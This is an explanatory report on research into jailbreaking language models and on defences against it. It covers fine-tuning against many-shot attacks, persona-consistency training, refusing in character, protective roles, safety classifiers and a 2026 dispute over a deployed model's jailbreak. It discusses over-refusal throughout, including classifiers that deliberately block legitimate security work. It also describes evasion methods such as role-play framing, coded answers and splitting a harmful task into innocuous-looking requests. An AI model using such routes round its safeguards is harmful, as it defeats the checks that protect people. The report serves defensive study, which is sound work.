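| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
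| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insulting the user | 4% | 37% | 99% | 99% |

Stripping the markers worked as well as fine-tuning against harmful requests, though not against insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because an 8B model may be too weak to recognise a dialogue with unfamiliar markers. Stripping may therefore help larger models less. When Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 unusual speaker labels, the jailbreak seemed to become more effective.

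After fine-tuning, the log-probability of harmful replies also stopped rising with the number of demonstrations in three of the four tests. It still rose slowly for the first set of harmful requests. Extrapolating from that trend, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the jailbreak might start to work again at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens.

They attribute the difference from the 2024 results to the imitation markers in their training data, without which the fine-tuned model didn't generalise. The length of the training prompts may also matter. They trained on up to 49 harmful demonstrations or 65 insulting ones and tested on no more than 48, so they never tested more demonstrations than the model had seen in training. The 2024 study trained on ten and tested on 30. The paper gives the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts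 of 128,000, so longer tests seem possible. Until someone runs them, the flat curve could still mean that training only raises the number of demonstrations the attack needs.

The side effects were small. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the fine-tuned model refused less often than the original. It did as well as the original on a puzzle that it could solve only by learning from examples, which eases the worry that blocking harmful demonstrations would damage in-context learning. Its score on a standard conversation test fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

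Fine-tuning made ordinary chat slightly worse. In side-by-side comparisons, judges preferred the original model's answers in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied harmless training data would fix this.

In another variant, they trained the model to predict some of the invented assistant's harmful turns as well as the final refusal. This flattened the curve very well, but they dropped it because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour.

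### Making safety independent of the persona

For role-play, the corresponding aim is a model whose safety doesn't depend on the character it plays. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, state this as a condition on the model's probabilities. For a harmful request *q* and any persona *p*:

P(safe answer | *p*, *q*) ≈ P(safe answer | *q*)

The persona may still change the tone and content of the answer, as long as it doesn't change whether the answer is safe. To train for this, they compare the model's responses to the same request with and without a persona, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they move apart:

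loss = Σ_y P(*y* | *q*) · log [P(*y* | *q*) / P(*y* | *p*, *q*)]

Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time without a persona and 20% of the time with one. If refusing and complying are the only outcomes, the loss is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80), or about 1.34. If training raises the refusal rate with the persona to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.02. The training holds the distribution without a persona fixed, because otherwise training could lower the loss by making the model as unsafe without a persona as with one.

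This kind of loss rewards consistency but doesn't distinguish safe answers from harmful ones. Li and colleagues therefore add preference optimisation on pairs of safe and harmful answers. They also add supervised fine-tuning on harmless tasks to limit over-refusal. The training uses self-play, in which an automated search looks for personas that jailbreak the current model, and the model then trains on them.

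They tested the result on personas of a different type from those used in training. The table gives the average attack success rate over seven sets of harmful requests and the average refusal rate over five sets of harmless ones.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B: attack success | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmless refused | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
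| None added | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Preference optimisation only | 44.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone made Qwen much safer, but more than tripled its refusals of harmless requests. The full method was safer still and caused fewer of those refusals in Qwen, though not in Llama. The consistency loss contributed only a small part of the safety gain. When Li and colleagues removed it and kept the other two kinds of training, the attack success rate rose by 4.5 points to 9.9% in Qwen and by 2 points to 7.2% in Llama.

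The protection was also uneven. On the forbidden questions that Shen and colleagues compiled for their study of DAN prompts, the attacks still succeeded 17.6% of the time on Qwen and 13.3% on Llama. General ability held steady in Llama and fell by about two points in Qwen. Role-play scores fell only slightly. For instance, the score for staying consistent with a character went from 2.83 to 2.82 for Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 for Llama.

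Li and colleagues justify their method with information theory. A response can't reveal more about the persona than the average KL divergence between the responses with personas and any fixed distribution that ignores personas, so shrinking that divergence limits the persona's influence. However, KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and they trained with the opposite order from the theorem's so that the model wouldn't settle on a single stock refusal. The theorem therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

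A model trained this way is only as safe in character as it is without a persona, so harmful requests it already answers when asked plainly will remain a problem. If the training worked perfectly, it would also remove the safety gain that Qin and colleagues found when models played moral paragons.

### Refusing in character

Qin and colleagues designed their own defence, MD-Shield, for a narrower purpose. It counters the argument that staying in character requires the model to comply, which was common in the reasoning traces they studied. They collected cases in which a model had complied and had GPT-4 rewrite each one as an example of good behaviour. In the rewritten reasoning, the model acknowledges that the character would be inclined to help, checks whether the request could cause real harm, and rejects loyalty to the role as an excuse. It then refuses in the character's voice, without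 mentioning AI or safety policies. For example, a thief might refuse out of professional pride, or a villain because he considers petty crime beneath him.

The examples also teach the model to sort requests into four types: harmful in the real world, mildly harmful, dual use, and purely fictional. A request for a magic spell in a fantasy story is purely fictional, so the character should fulfill it. If a request is mildly harmful, the character offers an alternative. In one example, a character asked to write a defamatory letter suggests a lawful confrontation based on evidence.

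After removing preachy and repetitive examples, the researchers had 180 left. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these and a set of harmless role-play dialogues, then compared the resulting model with three other defences that work on a model's reasoning. RealSafe-R1 uses 15,000 examples of reasoning about safety, and STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples based on written policies. SafePath needs much less data because it only starts the model's reasoning with a short safety reminder.

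The table shows attack success rates, with role fidelity out of 1 in brackets where the researchers measured it.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, no defence | MD-Shield | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 | SafePath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MD-Trace, new cases | 25.8% (0.95) | 8.6% (0.98) | 5.0% (0.93) | 10.9% (0.96) | 33.0% (0.98) |
| MD-Trace, new characters | 7.8% (0.97) | 4.4% (0.94) | 3.3% (0.94) | 3.3% (0.96) | 8.9% (0.99) |
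| Persuasion prompts | 40.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 35.3% |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 14.2% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| SORRY-Bench role-play | 6.6% (0.92) | 2.3% (0.91) | 5.2% (0.70) | 2.7% (0.43) | 8.7% (0.91) |

MD-Shield did well for such a small training set, and the drop from 40.7% to 6.0% on persuasion prompts suggests that it learned more than the wording of its own benchmark. But RealSafe-R1 complied less often in four of the five tests. In favor of MD-Shield, Qin and colleagues argue that its rivals achieve safety by abandoning the character. That was true on SORRY-Bench, where STAR-1 in particular fell back on generic refusals, but on MD-Trace all the models stayed in character almost equally well.

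Developers who pay for a character want the model to stay in role, since a maths tutor that drops the role whenever a pupil asks something awkward is a poor product. Benchmarks disagree on whether general safety training causes models to drop their roles, and it is still unclear which benchmark is the better guide.

Some of the gains are uncertain. The test on new characters used 16 characters, and if each had the usual five cases, the fall from 7.8% to 4.4% is a difference of about three responses. The new cases may also have been unusually easy to refuse, since Qwen3-8B complied with 25.8% of them, compared with an average of about 46% across the four kinds of character in the main benchmark.

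### Training a model to reason about safety

RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 are evidence that training a model to reason about safety can help it resist role-play and persuasion, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the reasoning. Comparing RealSafe-R1 with MD-Shield mixes differences in defence with differences in the underlying model, because RealSafe-R1 derives from DeepSeek-R1 and MD-Shield from Qwen3-8B.

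Qin and colleagues relate these methods to deliberative alignment (Guan et al., 2024), which rests on the premise that explicit reasoning helps a model recall its safety policies and make safer decisions. Other work they cite shows that attackers can also hijack this reasoning and use it to plan harm. Qin and colleagues' own traces suggest how this might happen in role-play, since a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to generate a justification for complying.

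Reminding a model to be careful worked much less well than training it. With SafePath's opening reminder, Qwen3-8B complied slightly more often on MD-Trace than with no defence. In a separate check on Llama 3.1 8B, Qin and colleagues told the model to look for moral justifications in its reasoning and refute them, but the attack success rate fell only from 44.3% to 35.5%. They infer that a model's reasoning can override a safety instruction in the prompt just as it can override safety training. The warnings against many-shot jailbreaking worked far better, but they were tested against a different attack on a different model, and were placed both before and after the prompt.

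### Roles that protect

A persona in the system prompt can also make a model more cautious, as the "Safety Monitor" role did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), Zhou, Ding and colleagues told models that they were also a mother and a school principal and must not act against the values of those roles. In the full method, the same model then reviews each answer separately in each role. If it objects in either role, it revises the answer, for up to two rounds.

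Zhou and colleagues argue that a role conveys values more flexibly than a list of rules. In one of their examples, a model given written principles explained how to discredit legitimate dissenters. When given the two roles instead, it refused and cited respect, fairness and integrity, values nobody had listed for it.

In the main result, the share of DeepSeek-V3's answers that were unsafe fell from 81.4% to 3.6% on WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. The table shows the effects of the prompt and the reviews separately, and compares roles with written safety principles.

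| Model | No defence | Principles in prompt | Roles in prompt | Principles, with reviews | Roles, with reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 32.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.4% | 50.2% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 34.8% | 35.4% | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 27.0% | 20.0% | 18.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 19.8% | 16.0% | 13.6% | 3.0% |

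When used only as a prompt, the two roles did better than written principles in two models and worse in three. With the reviews added, they did better in all five. Most of DeepSeek's improvement therefore came from checking and rewriting answers. A reviewer asked only to judge a finished answer may be less affected by the story that prompted it, which is also one reason to use external classifiers.

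The choice of role also matters. In tests on Qwen3-8B, the role "mother" protected better than the vaguer "parent", and writing a new description of the role for each request raised the share of failed attacks by 3.5 percentage points. Letting the model pick a role for each request worked less well than always using "mother", because it tended to pick roles that sounded suitable, such as content moderator, but gave less protection.

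Zhou and colleagues also tested general knowledge and reasoning, and Qwen3-8B's average score hardly changed (55.1 without the roles, 54.6 with the full method). Models rarely refuse such questions, so these tests would miss most over-refusal. The best roles were mainly guardians of children. The researchers' explanation is that content safe for children is generally safe, though that standard might be rather strict for someone writing a crime novel.

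### Weighing safety against over-refusal

Thomas and colleagues did count refusals of harmless requests when they compared prompts in ProMoral-Bench. One prompt gave the model the protective role of a careful, safety-conscious assistant. Others gave it five examples of good behaviour, with or without a short explanation of each decision. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmful requests the model answered, and the second is the share of harmless requests it refused.

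| Model | Plain instructions | Role | Examples | Examples with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.7% / 3.0% | 30.0% / 3.3% | 40.8% / 1.5% | 37.5% / 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0% / 29.3% | 11.1% / 26.7% | 9.0% / 20.0% | 11.1% / 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.1% / 1.0% | 31.0% / 7.5% | 29.5% / 2.3% | 9.2% / 19.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1% / 1.0% | 20.8% / 9.2% | 32.3% / 8.5% | 29.2% / 2.5% |

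Across the four models combined, the role significantly reduced compliance with harmful requests without significantly increasing refusals of harmless ones (p = 0.82). But the combined test may hide increases in individual models. Gemini and DeepSeek refused noticeably more harmless requests with the role, while Claude, which had little room to become safer, refused slightly fewer.

The wording of the role also affected how often the model refused. When Thomas and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be a typical reasonable adult instead of a safety-conscious assistant, it answered 40% of the harmful requests, up from 30%. It refused 0.8% of the harmless requests, down from 3.3%.

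Examples with reasons had a clearer drawback. Thomas and colleagues compared them with a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking but gave no examples. The examples made models safer but also significantly more likely to refuse harmless requests. This increase came mainly from Gemini, which went from refusing none of them to refusing 19.2%.

The examples included two harmless requests that the assistant answered and three harmful ones that it refused. They showed the model both what to answer and what to refuse, whereas the demonstrations in the 2024 many-shot test showed only refusals. The five examples also came from the same dataset as the test questions, which probably made them more effective than examples would be against an unfamiliar jailbreak.

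### What happens to villains

Writers and game designers need characters who lie, threaten and betray. Safety training may already make these characters worse. In the tests by Yi and colleagues, models played villains less faithfully than any other kind of character. The researchers calculate the fidelity score as:

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

A judge model rates the severity of each lapse in character from 1 to 5. *D* is the sum of these ratings, and *D*ₘ is the highest. *T*, the number of turns the character speaks, offsets the greater chance of a lapse in a longer performance. A character who speaks twice and has one lapse of severity 3 scores 3.5. A further lapse of severity 2 lowers the score to 2.5.

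Models lost the most points on traits such as deceit and manipulation. Scores fell whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing it, and step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. A model's skill at ordinary conversation was a poor predictor of how well it played villains. GLM-4.6 played them best, scoring 2.96.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and report that models with strong safety alignment did particularly badly at playing villains. That is plausible, since the traits the models portrayed worst are the ones that safety training discourages. But models from different companies differ in much besides safety training. Villains also make up only 2.6% of the roughly 55,000 portrayals in the collection that the scenes came from. If they are as scarce in pretraining data, models may play them badly because they have seen few examples. Comparing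 one model before and after safety training would separate these explanations.

In the nearly 240,000 dilemmas of *RoleCDE*, models also tended to put ordinary morality before a role's values. This tendency varied considerably by role category but hardly at all with the difficulty of the dilemma.

A difference in tasks explains why these results seem to conflict with the MD-Trace results, in which villain personas raised harmful compliance in most models. In a dilemma, the moral option is one of the answers on offer, so a model can choose it and still do what the user asked. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to fail the user and perhaps leave the role as well. The competing-objectives explanation would therefore predict worse conduct in the jailbreaks than in the dilemmas.

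Fidelity and harmful compliance also depend on different parts of the text. As noted earlier, a model can play a villain crudely and still give dangerous instructions. It also seldom needs those instructions to play one convincingly. For example, a scene in which a poisoner charms a victim depends on the charm, and the reader doesn't need to know the dose. Current training may therefore soften the manner that fiction needs while sometimes letting through the information that causes harm.

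It should then be possible to protect users without making models worse at playing villains. Li and colleagues measured only small losses in role-play skill, which is encouraging, but an average over many characters could hide a loss confined to villains. MD-Shield teaches models playing villains to find reasons for declining, which is useful when a user wants real instructions, but the villains may also decline when the story calls for a betrayal. The harmless dialogues in its training data should reduce this risk, but its main results cover only harmful requests.

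*RoleCDE* takes the opposite approach and fine-tunes models to decide more as their characters would. The models kept their general role-play and reasoning ability after this training. But a model trained to follow a villain's values in a dilemma might also follow them when a user asks for help with a crime, so a developer using this method would need to retest refusals afterwards. To play villains better and still refuse reliably, the model would have to make a villain's choices inside the story and detect when an answer could help someone do harm outside it.

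## How well do deployed systems hold up?

Most of the tests described so far sent prompts directly to a model. Companies usually add safeguards around the models they sell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to comply may still not get the answer to the user. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to organisations Anthropic has approved.

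Anthropic describes several layers of protection. Safety training acts inside the model. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen each conversation as it happens. Offline monitoring checks for misuse afterwards, and access controls limit who can use the model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

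### Why it helps to read the answer

A role-play or few-shot jailbreak changes the context of the model that writes the answer. But the answer must still contain the harmful information to be useful to the user, even if it is framed as a story.

An output classifier is a second model that checks whether the answer contains forbidden content. It is trained to label content correctly, not to be helpful or stay in character, so the wrapper around a request doesn't create the same conflict in it as in the first model. If the classifier receives only the answer, its input doesn't include the persona, the story or the hundreds of demonstrations that came before.

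Chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the classifier has to check the answer before it is complete. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained theirs to estimate, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and successive estimates would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.30, the answer stops at the third token, even though the fourth estimate would have been below the threshold.

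Training counts each estimate separately at first, then gradually shifts to the highest estimate so far. This penalises a brief false alarm in a harmless answer, because one is enough to cut the answer off.

This defence fails if the answer looks harmless by itself. A user may get the model to disguise its answer so that only someone who has seen the request can interpret it. Sharma and colleagues therefore added an input classifier trained to block requests for coded answers, among other things.

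### The same text from different users

Some answers are dangerous only in the wrong hands, and reading them more closely doesn't help. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's security) | Block |
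| Low-risk dual use | Finding software flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow |

A hired security tester and a criminal may need identical code. A classifier can't tell which of them is asking, just as a model can't check a user's claim to have permission. Fable's classifiers deal with this uncertainty by blocking more than necessary. Anthropic calls the extra blocking a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, many jailbreaks unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway, but honest users lose help with ordinary security work.

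Restricted access can give some of that help back. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. An approved user could still misuse the model or lose control of an account.

### The 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, a list in plain language of what the classifiers should block and allow. On chemical weapons, for example, it allows explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training used the list to write both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers then translated these, reworded them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks to make the classifiers' training data more varied.

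The researchers tested two versions of the system, and the paper's best-known results don't all describe the same one. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it through a bug bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

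The testers submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. They had tried role-play, few-shot prompts and templates such as DAN, but none of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. The best reports mostly reworded the questions to seem innocent, or drew out very long answers that scored points with the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the grader was weaker than the classifiers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

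The second version was practical to deploy, but it was tested against a fixed set of automated attacks instead of human attackers. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks that differed from their training data from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

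The researchers also replayed a sample of the human testers' prompts with different safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% of the time on one with it. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Safety training seems to have helped very little here, but the testers had often softened their questions to get past the classifiers, which may have given the model less to refuse.

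### Reading both sides at lower cost

Later testing found ways past this design. Some attacks scattered a request through harmless text, and others disguised the answer. These disguises can make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. Both losses are much larger than those most role-play wrappers cause. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, worried that attackers would find disguises that reduced accuracy less.

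Their main change was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. A coded answer is easier to recognise beside the instructions for the code. But this classifier needed 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the researchers looked for a way to use it less often.

A linear probe scores harmfulness using the guarded model's own internal states. It combines numbers the model has already computed into a single score, much as the studies of refusal measured a state's position along a direction. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

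The probe checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is the log-odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a probability of about 33%. The combination did better than the probe or the classifier alone, probably because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a low-compute first filter, though OpenAI's looks for sensitive topics such as biology instead of jailbreak attempts.

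Human testers attacked each stage of the design, this time with eight questions. The table shows the number of high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative cost | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
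| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system costs far less, but the evidence that it protects better is weaker because it rests on a single successful jailbreak. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The researchers also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between some of the rounds.

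Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But when they reran the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that improvement.

### What the latest system card measures

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has some tests with the production safeguards switched on and others with them off. The general tests of harmful requests had them off. They show how the model itself behaves, either with no system prompt or with the one that Claude.ai uses:

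| Test of Fable 5.1, production safeguards off | No system prompt | Claude.ai system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single harmful requests: harmless responses | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single harmless requests: refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child safety, multi-turn: appropriate throughout | 84% | 100% |

The system prompt cut the rate of harmful responses to single requests from about 5.3% to 0.5%, but caused a few unnecessary refusals. Without it, many of the failures were answers that refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and says that many of them actively discouraged drug use.

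In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm. Anthropic reports the results by subject, separately from those for single requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

The harmful-request tests have no separate score for role-play or many-shot jailbreaking. Role-play comes up only in the comments of reviewers, who found the model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user described the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Claude Opus 5. These findings show that the problem persists in current models, but not how often it occurs.

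The card reports jailbreak tests run against the model with its cybersecurity safeguards switched on. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek 100 harmful and 100 dual-use pieces of information. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. These results can't be compared directly with those in the table above, because the subject, the attacker and the safeguards all differ.

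### Fixed prompts and testers who adapt

A fixed set of prompts is good for comparing versions of a system, since every version gets the same test. However, it contains only attacks somebody has already thought of, while a determined person reads each refusal and tries something else.

Anthropic has automated part of this process. In one test, a model without safety training makes up to 400 attempts to get past a system's safeguards. It is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives success rates of 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says most of the tasks were simple and that it had seen no successes on more realistic ones. In a revised version of the test, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5.

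Opus 4.8 is also Fable's fallback, so when the classifiers stop a user, that user reaches a model that is easier to jailbreak but less capable. Part of Fable's protection is to limit how much harm a successful jailbreak can do.

People also attacked Fable 5 in a public bug bounty. SC Media reports about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, with two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks and no universal ones. Even if every hour had the same chance of success, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours would be consistent with a true rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. A group that spent several thousand hours might well find one.

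Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers for blocking jailbreaks, including a version that used two in sequence. No participant in a bounty programme found a jailbreak that got this version to answer all eight test questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was permitted defensive work. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into individually acceptable requests without telling Fable the goal. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, each with help from a weaker model. A classifier that checks each request separately has little to flag when every request looks harmless. Monitoring a user's activity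 across conversations is more likely to reveal the full task, but not if the user completes the last steps elsewhere.

Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking these safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible". *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. It also found that both models resisted most attempts, but that more succeeded than the overall figures suggest.

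### The dispute over Claude Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government decided that Fable's safeguards weren't good enough. Soon after the release, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable with prompts alone, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of the researchers' report, it placed export controls on both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both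 models for everyone.

The government's side came mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who wrote about the dispute on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026), he said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem before the government acted. He denied any link to the company's earlier clashes with the administration and thought the matter would be easy to resolve. The article also cites a Semafor report in which a person close to the White House said that Amazon had alerted the government and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with officials.

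On 17 June, Wired reported that officials would let Fable return only if Anthropic could make its safeguards resistant to jailbreaks. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* (2026), a summary of that article, also says that the National Security Agency had found ways around Fable's limits on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Anthropic's timeline mentions only the Amazon report and software flaws, so it is unclear exactly what the government was reacting to.

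Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company also said that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, just as no software is free of vulnerabilities. It argued that a jailbreak's importance depends on whether it allows one minor behaviour or a whole class of harmful ones, and that nobody had found the second kind for Fable.

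The government had grounds for concern even if Anthropic was right about this particular jailbreak. Anthropic itself had said that the underlying model could do serious damage without safeguards, and someone got past part of them within days. The fix also came quickly once the government intervened. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic's timeline doesn't address Sacks's claim that the company earlier refused to act.

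The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but it gives no figures from the tests. Anthropic still maintained that some jailbreaks were inevitable, so the government evidently accepted less than the complete resistance it had reportedly demanded.

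Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its criteria resemble those in the Frontier Model Forum's proposal, but it also considers how easy the jailbreak is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other criteria. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but would score 0 today. Anthropic says the jailbreak that took Fable offline would also score at or near 0. That is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the rating.
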